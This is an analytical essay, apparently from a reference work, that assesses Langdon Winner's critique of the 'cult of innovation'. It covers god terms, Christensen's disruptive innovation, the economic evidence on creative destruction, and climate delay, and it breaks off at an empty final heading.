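# Langdon Winner's critique of the cult of innovation

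## Winner's claim that innovation has become an object of worship

Langdon Winner is an American political theorist who studies technology. According to the university teaching slides *Langdon Winner, ¿Tienen política los artefactos?, y las Críticas al constructivismo*, he finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 1973, taught at Leiden, MIT and two campuses of the University of California, and from 1985 worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. His best-known essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", argues that machines and technical systems can embody arrangements of power, so choosing between technologies is often also a political choice. From 2014 onwards he argued that business people, academics and officials revere "innovation", and he called the beliefs, rituals and moral lessons surrounding it "the cult of innovation".

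Winner had criticized faith in technology before. *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (1984) attacked the idea that the personal computer would cure social ills. It opens with a parody of the *Communist Manifesto* in which the specter haunting society is the computer revolution. The religious language in its epigraph comes from two computer enthusiasts, who promised "salvation".

In August 2014, Winner gave a keynote at a conference on science, technology and society hosted by the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in Daejeon. Afterwards he gave an interview to Nick Ishmael-Perkins of SciDev.Net, a news site on science and development, and reprinted it on his blog as *The ideology of "innovation"* (2014). On 19 February 2015 he gave the lecture "Planet of the Apps" to faculty and graduate students at James Madison University in Virginia, according to the university's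 online notice *Dr. Langdon Winner* (2015). He gave the lecture again in Spain that November. The slides for *Planet of the Apps* (2015) are dated 3 November, and the University of Málaga's record lists the event under education sciences, which fits a script that ends with school reform. He next took up the subject at a workshop for engineers and social scientists at Carnegie Mellon University on 15 and 16 April 2016, funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The website Resilience published his essay *The Cult of Innovation* (2017) in June 2017, and a nearly identical text became chapter 8 of the open-access workshop volume *Engineering a Better Future*, edited by Subrahmanian, Odumosu and Tsao (2018). The 2017 essay has a section on democratic control of technology that the 2018 chapter lacks. Winner lectured on the subject again in 2020 and 2021.

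### Innovation as a god term

The central concept, the "god term", comes from *The Ethics of Rhetoric* (1953) by Richard M. Weaver, an American scholar of rhetoric. A god term is a word whose prestige is so unquestioned that people rank other values by their relation to it. Where "progress" is a god term, calling a bill or a factory progressive partly wins people over before anyone gives a reason. Weaver also described the opposite, the "devil term", which discredits whatever it is applied to. Winner doesn't use this second concept, though it is needed to explain the history of "innovation".

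Winner's earlier examples are revolution, progress and frontier. From the late 1700s into the twentieth century, "revolution" suggested upheaval with wonderful results. "Progress" stood for the hope that knowledge would grow and benefit everyone. "Frontier", the American favourite, kept its appeal as its meaning shifted from the open continent to the horizons of science, then to the space programme of the 1960s and later to cyberspace.

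"Innovation" now has the same role. Winner traces the word to the Latin *innovare*, to renew, and says it commonly means creating new things that people expect to renew the world. This makes goodness part of the word's meaning, so a critic of innovation seems to be objecting to improvement itself. Winner attributes the word's popularity to an aura of personal creativity, in which people picture themselves starting firms, reviving regional economies and taking a leading part in the future.

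Weaver's definition requires a god term to rank other values, not merely to be popular. Winner's evidence that innovation does this is that business and policy people condemn taxation and public planning for slowing it. John Patrick Leary, a scholar of American literature, gives a clearer example in Tribune's *The Innovation Cult* (2019). During her 2016 presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton promoted an "innovation agenda" that included forgiving the student debts of start-up founders. The proposal used the undisputed value of innovation to justify debt relief, which voters dispute. Winner's claim that innovation is *the* god term of the age is weaker. In the 2014 interview he named two current god terms, innovation and sustainability, and sustainability drops out of the later texts without explanation.

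### Recipes, gadgets and homilies

Winner bases his claim that innovation has become a cult on how people pursue it, not just on the prestige of the word. He begins with the search for a recipe. In research centres, university departments, journals and book series, people try to work out which corporate culture, management style, curriculum or mix of engineers and artists will produce innovation. He compares them to alchemists looking for the philosopher's stone. Advice spreads from Silicon Valley, Seattle or Cambridge to places that hope to repeat their success. For example, the historian Matthew Wisnioski reports in *What's Wrong With Innovation?* that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distributed blueprints for "Innovation Districts" to municipalities across the country.

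The alchemy comparison is unfair to some of this work. Alchemists never made gold, but some firms and regions do bring out more new products than others, and why they do is an empirical question. The comparison fits better when a city copies the outward features of Silicon Valley without knowing which of them mattered. Winner was not the first to doubt such efforts. Wisnioski notes that an occasional economist questioned the long-term benefits of regional innovation schemes in the 1980s and 1990s.

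Winner includes himself in his criticism. He taught in an undergraduate programme called Design, Innovation and Society, which grew out of an earlier one in Product Design and Innovation, and he admits that he and his colleagues had their own favourite recipes for motivating students. His account is stronger because he is describing talk he heard at work. But much of his evidence is classroom conversation, remarks from a friend in a design firm and impressions of business seminars. He offers no survey or count to show how common the attitudes are.

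When Winner asks young designers about the goal of their innovation, they often describe a handheld device much like an iPhone, only different. To see what the public honours as innovation, he searched the web for lists of the best innovations of 2015, including those of *Time* and *Popular Science*. He picked out virtual-reality headsets, a rolling *Star Wars* droid, earpieces that play music and monitor the heartbeat, a portable gluten sensor and an athletic shoe that the wearer can fasten with one hand. By his account, *Time* put the hoverboard scooter at the top of its list shortly before battery fires forced the recall of a reported half million of them. He gives special attention to Cuptime, a plastic cup that connects to a phone so that its owner can monitor how much water they drink, and remarks that one could also just watch.

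This list is a poor sample of innovation. Magazines compile such lists for readers who might buy something, and Winner chose a handful of entries from what he says were hundreds. By contrast, Margonelli (2025), in an editor's column for *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that the in-house research of the National Institutes of Health, a relatively small investment, yielded technologies that have contributed to $133 billion in US sales over forty years. Some of Winner's examples also do not deserve to be mocked. A person with coeliac disease has good reason to test a meal for gluten, and Nike developed the shoe after a teenager with cerebral palsy asked for one he could fasten himself. Winner remarks that the advertisements do not specify what the other hand might be doing, but some wearers cannot use that hand to tie a lace.

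The lists work better as a sample of what people apply the word *innovation* to, which is the claim Winner needs to support. Leary reaches a similar result by looking at omissions. People rarely speak of an innovative plumber, carpenter or homemaker, or of innovative chemical weapons, though all of these can fit the dictionary definition. In practice, people use the term for profitable, white-collar novelty and presume that it is benevolent. But Winner himself said in the 2014 interview that marketers in the 1930s sold toasters and refrigerators in the same way, as a share in the modern world. This suggests that gadget worship is older than the cult of innovation and that only the vocabulary has changed.

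Winner also makes a charge of elitism, arguing that the likely outcomes of celebrated innovation serve well-to-do consumers and global firms. He finds a tacit admission of this in the names of programmes that try to do otherwise. Stanford has a Center for *Social* Innovation, and his own colleagues speak of "good" or "ethical" innovation, so he infers that people must already suspect that the plain noun means something less admirable. The inference is ingenious but weakly supported. The historian Benoît Godin partly bears it out in *Innovation Theology* (2020), which reports that writers began to add adjectives such as "responsible" and "sustainable" around 1990 because they wanted a different kind of innovation. Yet the term "social innovation" goes back to the nineteenth century, well before "innovation" came to mean commercial technology, so "social" was not originally added in response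 to that meaning. Winner also gives no figures on who buys the products or who benefits. Wisnioski reports that two-thirds of Americans owned a smartphone within five years of the iPhone's appearance, and Winner himself in 2014 named mobile phones in developing countries as a good example of a useful innovation.

God terms carry moral lessons that divide people into groups. Winner writes that believers in revolution and in the frontier separated those who would carry the banner from those who stood in the way, and found it natural to remove or exterminate the second group. The lessons of innovation sound kinder. University teachers assure students who are paying large sums for their degrees that they can join a creative elect. Those who fail to disrupt anything are told that they had their chance and shouldn't ask for sympathy or handouts. Winner adds that Silicon Valley workshops reduce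 the message to "Innovate or Die!"

This is the most serious charge in the essay and the least documented. Winner writes the homilies himself, puts them in quotation marks without attributing them to anyone in particular, and concedes that the part about blame often goes unspoken. Real speakers can be milder. Leary quotes a processed-cheese executive in Denver who said in 2010 that a business has to innovate every day to grow, which is advice about companies and leaves open who deserves help. Winner needs to show that people extend this thinking from companies to individuals. Leary argues, without survey evidence, that once people think of innovation as a gift that some individuals possess, the unequal rewards of the economy start to look like the natural products of brilliance.

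### Whether the comparison with religion explains anything

Part of the comparison is plainly mockery. In the Málaga text Winner announces that he is speaking heresy and perhaps even blasphemy. His invitations suggest that dissent is more welcome than those words imply. The NSF's programme on the science of science and innovation policy funded the 2016 workshop, and in their introduction Subrahmanian and colleagues wrote of an innovation and design-thinking "fever" of their own accord. Such openness is hard to square with "unquestioning loyalty", one of the marks by which Winner identifies the cult.

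Still, the press used religious language too. When Steve Jobs died in 2011, *The Wall Street Journal* called him a "secular prophet", and *The New Yorker* put him on its cover at the gates of heaven, with St Peter looking him up on an iPad. The comparison with religion also helps describe confidence that exceeds the evidence. Godin quotes the European Commission, which in 2010 called innovation "our best means of successfully tackling major societal challenges", including climate change and ageing. In an earlier essay, *Innovation* (2015), he describes the result as a solution that policy-makers hold before anyone has inquired into the problem. Such official statements are far better evidence for Winner's claim than a smart cup, but he hardly uses them.

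The comparison with religion becomes more specific in development work. Winner repeats the anthropologist Arturo Escobar's observation that programmes which send students to Africa with solar cookers have a missionary quality, since the visitors once brought the Bible and now bring technology. In *Innovation and the Neoliberal Idioms of Development*, Leary hears the same missionary tone in TED, the organisation behind the well-known series of short talks. The fault in this approach is that missionaries broadcast without listening, and so discount what local people know. As a remedy, Winner tells his students to spend several months getting to know the people and their needs before they design anything.

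The term "cult" cannot explain why people praise innovation. A dean who renames a degree to attract applicants, or a scientist who adds "innovation" to a grant proposal, may not believe in it at all. People who want money or are imitating others would use much the same language as believers. To tell them apart, one would look for people who keep promoting innovation even when doing so is against their own interests, and Winner offers no such case.

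### The other critics

In the 2014 interview Winner said that he did not know any other innovation critics and that there probably needed to be more. There were already a few, and more had joined them by the time he declared himself a heretic in Málaga. In 2014 the writer Evgeny Morozov called innovation a "naive fetish" in *The New Republic* and took its support from both parties as a sign of how little it meant. Two months before the Daejeon conference, the historian Jill Lepore attacked her Harvard colleague Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation in *The New Yorker*. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel published "95 Theses on Innovation" in 2015, casting himself as a Luther for the digital age. In April of that year Leary began his series *Keywords for the Age of Austerity* with an entry on "innovation".

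Religious imagery was common among these critics. Wisnioski reports that critics regularly described innovation culture as a cult, its leaders as corrupt prophets and its aspiring innovators as brainwashed disciples. Winner's use of Weaver's concept is more distinctive, because it lets him group "innovation" with older words and ask what each of them led people to overlook. He seems to have worked largely apart from the others, since the reference lists of the 2017 essay and the 2018 chapter include none of these four.

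Winner also expected the fascination with innovation to last for decades. According to Wisnioski, the consensus began to break down much sooner. Leftist intellectuals led the attack during Barack Obama's second term, and by the 2016 election politicians and pundits on the right were also denouncing "Big Tech". The demand to innovate still drives change worldwide, so the practice has lasted as Winner predicted, even though the word has lost its unquestioned prestige.

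### A word that used to be an accusation

Winner calls innovation an inherently positive concept, but for most of its history the word was closer to a devil term. Godin writes that the Greek *kainotomia* meant introducing change into the established order, and that it was subversive. From the fourth century, Christian writers used the Latin *innovo* for the renewal of the soul, a return to an original purity, and Winner's etymology draws on this sense. The English Reformation brought the word into everyday speech as an accusation. A proclamation of Edward VI in 1548 forbade anyone to "innovate" a rite of the Church on his own authority and threatened offenders with prison. Catholics and Protestants accused each other of innovating, the Scots and the English Parliament accused Charles I, and royalists accused republicans. Inventors avoided the word, and Francis Bacon never applied it to his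 experimental method. As late as 1888, an edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* described communism as a set of schemes of "social innovation" against private property.

French socialists began to rehabilitate the term "innovation" in the nineteenth century. Leary notes that in about 1914 the dance instructor Vernon Castle adapted the Argentine tango into a "decent" American version and named it the Innovation. Governments completed the reversal after the Second World War, when "technological innovation" came to mean bringing inventions to market for the sake of growth.

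This history supports Winner's main point. People once used "innovation" to condemn and now use it to praise, so its present appeal cannot come simply from the merits of new things. Godin goes further and argues that the modern concept kept much of the old religious vocabulary but made it approving. In his account, the heretic's excessive liberty became entrepreneurship, and the conspirator's scheme became strategy and policy.

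Historians disagree with Winner about who raised the word's standing. Winner dates its rise in technology policy to the mid-twentieth century and emphasizes the role of the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Godin calls the Schumpeter story a legend and credits engineers, managers and officials, among them Robert Charpie, a Union Carbide executive who chaired an influential Commerce Department report on innovation in 1967. According to Virginia Tech's summary of Wisnioski's *Every American an Innovator* (2025), the book also rejects explanations of innovation culture that rely on heroic entrepreneurs or villainous capitalists. It traces that culture to a new class of experts who spread their methods from the cornfields of 1940s Iowa to Silicon Valley. One of them was J. Herbert Hollomon, a federal official of the 1960s who appears in *How the Government Got Into Innovation* (2025). The word "cult"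 leaves out this long campaign of persuasion, which had public money behind it. The history also complicates the charge of elitism, because Margonelli writes that President Nixon took up the idea of the innovator in 1972 as a practical antidote to the elitism of scientists.

The religious history of the word "innovation" also poses a problem for Winner. For about three centuries, kings and churchmen invoked piety against innovators, whom they described as violent men with private designs who gathered a sect and meant to overthrow the social order. Winner makes similar complaints about the advocates of disruption, that they are violent, narrow in their motives and contemptuous of what came before. The resemblance does not refute him, since the charge could be true of venture capitalists even if it was false of Puritans, but he needs some way to tell which changes deserve it.

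## Benign innovation and disruption

Winner asks whether a change respects the practice it alters. If it does, he calls it "graceful or benign innovation", which he defined on his 2015 slides as "graceful, largely beneficial changes within traditions of practice". The opposite is disruption, in which people set out to break an existing practice, usually for profit and market share. This distinction lets him admire new work in crafts, medicine, technology and music while attacking the cult of innovation.

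Winner's main example is the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis. By his account, Davis began in the 1940s as a rather ordinary bebop player and moved on to cool jazz, which was smoother and harmonically more complex. Davis then started or contributed to hard bop, orchestral jazz, jazz-rock fusion and hip-hop, often dropping a style at the height of its success. Winner grants that Davis interrupted the music but adds that he also "connected and uplifted". Winner's other example is Alice Waters, whose restaurant Chez Panisse opened in Berkeley in the 1970s. Waters disliked the overcooked, greasy food of the time and prepared fresh, local, organic ingredients simply. Her approach, known as California Cuisine, changed restaurant and home cooking across the United States and beyond.

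The definition is flawed because it includes "largely beneficial", which makes benign innovation good by definition. Winner complains that people treat "innovation" itself the same way. The distinction therefore has to rest on respect for tradition, which is hard to observe.

### Who decides whether a tradition was respected

Around 1970 Davis took up electric instruments and rock rhythms, and many jazz listeners rejected the result. Winner counts fusion among Davis's successes and doesn't mention these listeners. They could say that Davis had abandoned the tradition, though musicians who built on fusion could say that he had extended it. Waters is a similar case. Winner writes that she "took aim at" the prevailing cooking of her day, so she hardly respected the cooks who practised it. She counts as respectful only if the tradition is some other way of cooking. Almost any innovator could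 find some older tradition to respect in this way; the founder of an online marketplace, for example, could claim to be reviving the village fair.

A more workable test is whether people who prefer the old way can still have it. Davis's electric records did not stop anyone from playing bebop, and diners who disliked Chez Panisse could still order dishes with gravy at other restaurants. But people whose only local bookshop closes cannot easily replace it. Winner does not propose this test, but it fits both of his examples and does not require judging the innovator's attitude.

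Winner praised mobile phones in 2014 as a useful innovation for poor countries, but his slides reproduce a list of disruptions from Clayton Christensen's website that includes cellular phones displacing fixed-line telephony. Phone companies also sell them for profit, so neither motive nor mechanism distinguishes them from the disruptions he condemns. But many buyers in poor countries had no landline to lose. Mobile phones can do more harm where people depend on a landline network that its owner then closes. On this view, whether an innovation is benign depends on its effects in a particular place, which one cannot infer from the invention or the inventor.

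Practitioners know the tradition best, but leaving the decision to them would not settle the matter either, because they may have an interest in keeping competitors out. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald observe in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015) that many cities closely control taxi entry and prices, that taxi companies have rarely innovated, and that some of them contested the legality of Uber's services. If taxi companies could decide whether Uber respected their trade, passengers would have no say.

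### From creative destruction to disruptive innovation

Winner traces the enthusiasm for breaking things to the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter wrote that new goods, production methods, markets and forms of organization keep capitalism going by "incessantly" destroying the old economic structure and creating a new one. He called this creative destruction and "the essential fact about capitalism". Winner notes that Marx and Engels had said much the same in 1848, when they wrote that the bourgeoisie cannot exist without constantly revolutionizing the instruments of production. This comparison weakens Winner's case against Schumpeter, because Marx and Engels were describing capitalism, not advising manufacturers to disrupt industries, and the passage Winner quotes from Schumpeter is also a description.

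Economists have since turned the idea of creative destruction into a mathematical theory. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published the standard model in 1992 and shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for it. Klenow (2025) explains in *Sustained growth through creative destruction* that, in this model, a firm with a better product takes customers from the firm that sold the old one, and later loses them to another firm in the same way. The prospect of being displaced discourages firms from investing in research, but growth can still continue.

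The model includes something close to what Winner calls "smash and grab". Suppose a new firm develops a drug that is 10% better than the existing one and takes the whole market. Society gains a 10% improvement, but the firm may gain all the profits, most of them taken from its rival. Economists call this business stealing, and it could lead firms to innovate too much. Klenow reports that studies have consistently found a larger effect in the other direction, because later innovators build on earlier work without paying for it. On balance, firms innovate too little unless governments subsidize them.

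Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation is narrower. It explains why well-managed companies lose to weaker ones. Established firms keep improving their products for their most demanding customers, who usually bring the most profit. In time the products exceed what other customers need. A newcomer then offers something simpler and often cheaper, either to these neglected customers or to people who had never bought such a product. The established firms see little profit in that business, so they don't compete hard for it. The newcomer improves its product and moves upmarket. Disruption has occurred once mainstream customers switch in large numbers.

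The standard example is the personal computer, which displaced the minicomputer, a mid-sized machine that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and others sold to organizations. Minicomputer makers largely ignored the personal computer because it was meant for people who did not buy minicomputers. But personal computers improved quickly. According to Christensen and colleagues, the personal-computer maker Compaq increased its revenue more than tenfold and caught up with DEC in 12 years.

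Christensen and his co-authors do not consider Uber a disruptive innovation. It started in San Francisco, which already had plenty of taxis, and its customers were mostly people who already hired rides. Many of them thought Uber was better than a taxi from the beginning. Christensen and his co-authors therefore classify most of what Uber did as "sustaining" innovation, meaning that existing customers see it as an improvement.

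### "By all means break it"

Winner presents Christensen's theory of disruption as a plan of attack. In his version, Christensen looks for value inside an established field such as health care, hotels or education, cracks open the "container" that holds it and captures what pours out as profit. Winner sums up the advice by reversing an American saying: "If it ain't broke, by all means break it!" He also reverses the doctor's oath: "First do some harm!"

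He also compares disruption with the "shock doctrine", the journalist Naomi Klein's term for using disasters to push through market-centred policies. Klein argues that after an earthquake, war, coup or financial crash, political and business elites often restructure a society in ways that benefit themselves. In Málaga, Winner said that innovation projects "bear a strong resemblance" to these episodes. In the 2017 essay on Resilience, he made the stronger claim that creative destruction and disruptive innovation "play a role" in them, but he gave no example.

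In Klein's cases a sudden shock lets people in power impose changes, while in Christensen's theory customers leave established companies gradually and by choice. Christensen and colleagues point out that traditional department stores were still operating more than 50 years after the first discount store opened. Comparing the two works better when officials disrupt a public service on behalf of the people who use it, because those people may have no choice. Schools are therefore the most important of Winner's examples.

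### Schools

Winner criticizes *Disrupting Class*, a 2008 book about American schools by Christensen, Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson. He quotes a passage near the end in which they tell leaders "schooled in consensus" that "the tools of power and separation" are the key to reform. They advise those facing budget crises and teacher shortages to solve the problem by "facilitating disruption" rather than do less within the existing system. Winner concludes that Christensen openly embraces "divide and conquer".

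Winner misreads "separation" as splitting the opponents of reform. In Christensen's business writing, it means setting up a new division and keeping it apart from the main business, so that the company's old priorities don't deprive it of resources. The meaning in education is similar. A post from the Christensen Institute, a think tank that promotes Christensen's ideas, reports Horn's advice that politicians keep running the current system as before while using separation to make room for disruptive innovations, until these can grow by themselves. This approach leaves the opponents of reform alone.

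But Winner is right that the passage gives up on consensus. Horn warned that officials who use power too brazenly risk losing office, and the post's author replied that a conciliatory politician is not the ideal person to lead the change. The passage also supports the comparison with Klein better than Winner's own comments do, because it treats a shortage of money and teachers as an opportunity to restructure.

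Winner's broader complaint is about four reforms: high-stakes testing, the nationwide Common Core curriculum, charter schools (which he calls the privatization of public schools) and new computers combined with "student-centered learning". He says they devalue teachers' knowledge and creativity, neglect pupils' love of learning and produce "little if any" improvement in achievement. Only the last of the four is Christensen's proposal, as Winner's own slide indicates. Christensen and his co-authors even oppose part of what Winner objects to, since they want computers to replace standardization with teaching customized to each student, according to ASCD's *Disrupting Class* (2009), an interview with Horn. Boston's review, *Disrupting Class*, adds that they do not expect more spending on computers to improve schools by itself and do not put all the blame on teachers' unions.

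Winner offers thin evidence on achievement. He shows two headlines, one about falling scores on a national test and one about declining resilience among college students, and says that he often sees such students in his own classes. A national average cannot show which of the four reforms failed, or whether scores would have fallen further without them. Judging charter schools would require comparing their pupils with similar pupils elsewhere, and Winner cites no study that does this. He is also somewhat inconsistent in using test scores to condemn reforms that he faults for relying on tests. His claim that the reforms devalue teachers does not depend on scores, and he would do better to support it with evidence about teachers' work.

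### Did Christensen recommend disruption?

The 2015 article by Christensen and colleagues contradicts Winner's maxim. They write that the theory "does not dictate what managers should do", and that the slogan "Disrupt or be disrupted" can mislead. They advise established companies to keep improving products for their main customers rather than dismantle a business that still makes money, and to set up a separate division to deal with a real threat if one appears. They also complain that people use "disruption" loosely to justify whatever they already wanted to do. The article appeared a month after the Málaga lecture but before the 2017 essay and the 2018 chapter, and Winner revised neither to take account of it.

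Still, the theory is partly prescriptive. It holds that newcomers should avoid competing directly with stronger firms, and in Christensen's study of the disk drive industry, only 6% of newcomers that tried to win with better products succeeded. His earlier books were also less cautious. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), he and Michael Raynor wrote that disruptors are "on a path that will ultimately crush the incumbents". *Disrupting Class* plainly recommends disruption. Winner's attack is fair to that book and to the popular slogan, but not to the theory as Christensen stated it in 2015.

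The management scholars Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested whether Christensen's own examples fit the theory. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), they surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each of 77 cases from his books, without mentioning disruption until the end. They asked about four elements of the theory:

| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts did not find it |
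|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements exceeded what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases (9%) had all four elements. Requiring all four is demanding, since the second alone rules out 60 cases, and the results depend on expert judgement. But where experts on a case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured the theory. They recommend keeping the theory as a warning against complacency but not using it to make predictions.

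This result supports Winner's position better than his maxim does. If disruption is much less regular than Christensen claimed, a school board has little reason to accept that it is inevitable. King and Baatartogtokh also question the assumption that organizations exist to maximize shareholder value. That assumption does not fit the 9% of cases that involve nonprofits or regulated utilities. An expert on higher education told them that community colleges have a mission to provide access, which often conflicts with cutting costs. The same objection applies to public schools.

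### How much growth comes from destruction

In a footnote to his chapter in the 2018 volume edited by Subrahmanian and colleagues, Winner cites *How Destructive is Innovation?*, a 2016 working paper by Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (revised in 2018), as evidence that destruction "is not as productive as its advocates claim". The paper examines how much US productivity growth came from firms taking over their competitors' products, how much from firms improving their own products, and how much from entirely new products.

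No data set records this for the whole economy, so they inferred it from jobs. When one firm takes over another's product, employment tends to jump at the first and drop sharply at the second. When firms improve their own products, the changes are mostly smaller. The economists built a model with all three sources of growth and looked for the mix that best matched census records of private firms from 1983 to 2013. A model with creative destruction alone fitted badly. In such a model, large firms would almost never close, but in reality about 6% of them did each year, compared with about 8% of small firms. The revised paper gives these shares of productivity growth:

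| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Firms improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| New products | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

In the version published in *Econometrica*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) also conclude that most growth came from established firms and from improvements to existing products. This supports Winner's footnote and counts against Christensen, who, according to the working paper, argues that innovation is largely creative destruction and almost always comes from new firms.

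However, a quarter of growth is a lot. At the rates in the revised paper, creative destruction alone would have raised productivity by about 15% over the thirty years. Klenow, who co-wrote the study, argued in 2025 that the rates at which firms close and jobs disappear require "a prominent role for creative destruction". He adds that some firms may improve their own products because competitors threaten them, so part of the larger share may also depend on the threat of destruction. Official statistics may also miss some of the effect. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) estimates that they understated growth by about half a percentage point a year, because statisticians often estimate price changes for discontinued products from those of surviving products. Most of the missing growth came from hotels and restaurants, the sector Alice Waters works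 in.

*How Destructive is Innovation?* also categorizes innovations differently from Winner, by who owned the product that lost out and not by whether anyone respected a tradition. The paper's 2017 slides classify the Boeing 777 as creative destruction when it competes with an Airbus and as own improvement when it replaces an older Boeing. A new iPhone that replaces an old one is also own improvement, though it is the kind of gadget Winner mocks. If Chez Panisse took diners from other restaurants by serving better food, that would be creative destruction. The paper's figures therefore cannot show that benign innovation, in Winner's sense, produces more growth than disruption.

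Growth figures also do not show who is harmed by the change. Klenow notes that rapid creative destruction can leave workers unemployed for a time and then in jobs with lower wages. This supports Winner's concern about harm, but it is as much a reason to protect workers as to preserve the practices they worked in. The study has even less bearing on Winner's main example, because its data exclude the public and educational sectors.

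## Innovation as a reason for delay

Disruption does harm by breaking things that work. Winner also blames the cult of innovation for a quieter harm, which happens when people who could act wait for an invention instead. His argument has four steps:

1. Some grave problems have remedies that people already know how to apply.
2. Hope for future inventions leads people to postpone those remedies.
3. The postponement makes the problem worse.
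4. The appeal to innovation therefore works as an excuse.

He asks whether societies can innovate their way out of inequality too, but he works the argument out only for climate change.

### From evasion to procrastovation

In Málaga in 2015, Winner said that talk of innovation is often a "self-centered, self-interested excuse" for delay. He showed a slide headed "Innovation or Evasion?", remarked that the two words sound about the same when spoken quickly, and suggested that his own degree programme might be called Design, Evasion and Society. In the 2017 essay on Resilience, he coined "procrastovation" for putting off practical steps that could help right away, and called this perhaps the cult's main contribution to the climate crisis.

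Calling the delay procrastination softens the charge, since a procrastinator may sincerely mean to act. Winner also suggests a more innocent cause, the "deeply ingrained occupational habits" of people who succeeded in business by innovating. His main example, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, fits this description. The website of Gates's climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy (2023), quotes him as saying that his first thought about any tough problem is how innovation can help solve it.

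The remedies Winner named in 2015 were stiff worldwide carbon taxes and known ways to save energy, such as lower speed limits. In 2017 he added much less flying, lower energy use in housing, and public planning to deploy existing technology.

### What Gates proposed

In a talk of February 2010, Gates (2010), in *Innovating to zero!*, called for the world to stop emitting carbon dioxide by 2050. He based the talk on an equation:

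CO₂ = P × S × E × C

Here P is the number of people, S the services each person uses, E the energy per service and C the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. The world was emitting about 26 billion tons a year. Gates expected population to grow by a factor of 1.3 and services per person to more than double. Efficiency might cut the energy per service to a third or, at best, a sixth. With services exactly doubled and the best efficiency, emissions would be 26 × 1.3 × 2 ÷ 6, or about 11 billion tons. Gates's own figure was 13 billion at best. Emissions reach zero only if one of the factors reaches zero. Gates concluded that this factor had to be C, and that getting it to zero would take "energy miracles". By a miracle he meant something possible, like the microprocessor.

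The equation shows the limits of Winner's list. Driving more slowly and flying less reduce S or E, which lowers emissions but cannot end them. A carbon tax can also reduce C, because it makes clean power relatively cheaper. But Gates also said that warming depends on the sum of all emissions, which supports Winner's urgency. If known measures could cut annual emissions of 26 billion tons by a tenth, adopting them ten years earlier would avoid a full year's emissions.

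Winner quotes Gates selectively. He cites the line about moving breakthroughs "at full speed". Just before that line in the transcript *Bill Gates on energy*, Gates sets two tests for 2020: whether efficiency measures had started to reduce emissions, and whether breakthroughs were advancing fast enough. Winner leaves out the first test. He also uses Gates as his main example of someone who overlooks carbon taxes, but leaves out Gates's request in the same talk for a "CO2 tax, cap and trade". That request appears even in the shortened classroom version, National Geographic Learning's *Annotated Video Transcripts* (2016).

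Still, Gates gave early cuts less priority than Winner would. He judged them as important as progress on breakthroughs, or maybe slightly less. When his host asked about timing, he allowed "20 years to invent and then 20 years to deploy". But some environmentalists thought the talk made people more ambitious. AlterNet's *Did Bill Gates Just Give the Most Important Climate Speech* argued that most people could imagine cuts of 10% or 20%, and that Gates had made zero emissions a credible goal.

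Winner does credit Gates with pledging $1 billion of his own money to clean energy and recruiting other billionaires. Gates had invested at least $2 billion in climate technology by October 2025, according to Trellis' *Bill Gates* (2025).

### Driving at 45 miles an hour

In the 2014 interview, Winner proposed his most concrete remedy, which was to lower speed limits from 65 to 45 miles per hour. Air drag increases with the square of speed, so a car would lose 52% less energy to drag on each mile. A 60-mile trip would take 80 minutes instead of 55.

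Total fuel use falls by much less. The tyres lose nearly as much energy per mile at the lower speed, air conditioning runs for longer on a slower trip, and petrol engines tend to be less efficient under a light load. The limit also makes no difference in town traffic or to drivers who ignore it. If drag took half of a car's energy at 65 mph, the saving on the highway would be about 26%. If a third of all motor fuel were burned at that speed, and every driver obeyed, the total saving would be about 9%.

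Congress tried a milder version in 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, when it imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph. Ten years later, a National Research Council committee estimated that the limit saved about 2% of highway fuel and 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year, but added about a billion hours of time on the road. Critics put the fuel saving at 1% or less. Congress relaxed the limit in 1987 and repealed it in 1995. The measure worked at once and needed no invention, as Winner says, but the case for it rests more on safety than on fuel.

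### How much depends on new technology

The best-known estimates of what existing technology can do come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In 2020 it modelled a "faster innovation" route to net zero in which, the news site edie reported, almost half of the additional emissions cuts by mid-century would come from technologies not yet on the mass market. The IEA's 2021 roadmap also attributed almost half of the cuts in 2050 to such technologies. According to the World Economic Forum (2021), the roadmap required companies to fit carbon capture to ten industrial plants every month from 2030. The IEA's 2023 update lowered the share of cuts from technologies not yet on the market to about 35%, mainly because some of them had reached it.

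Estimates since then also give existing technology a large role. In *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization, and storage (CCUS)*, Hauber (2026) reports that more than 82% of the cuts in the IEA's 2025 scenario come from renewables, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency, and less than 5% from carbon capture. These categories are not limited to technology already on the market, since some ways of electrifying heavy industry are still new. The Energy Transitions Commission (ETC) estimated in 2026 that clean electrification could cut about 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost. The other 40%, from aviation, shipping, industrial heat and agriculture, needs solutions that cost more or are at an early commercial stage.

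Winner is therefore right about more than half of the problem, and Gates about the rest. Delay also makes the world more dependent on inventions. IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, updated in 2026, projects that warming will exceed 1.5 °C around 2030. Bringing it back down by 2100 would require removing carbon dioxide with machines and methods that nobody has proved at large scale. The faster emissions fall in the next two decades, the less carbon dioxide the world will need to remove.

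### Research or deployment?

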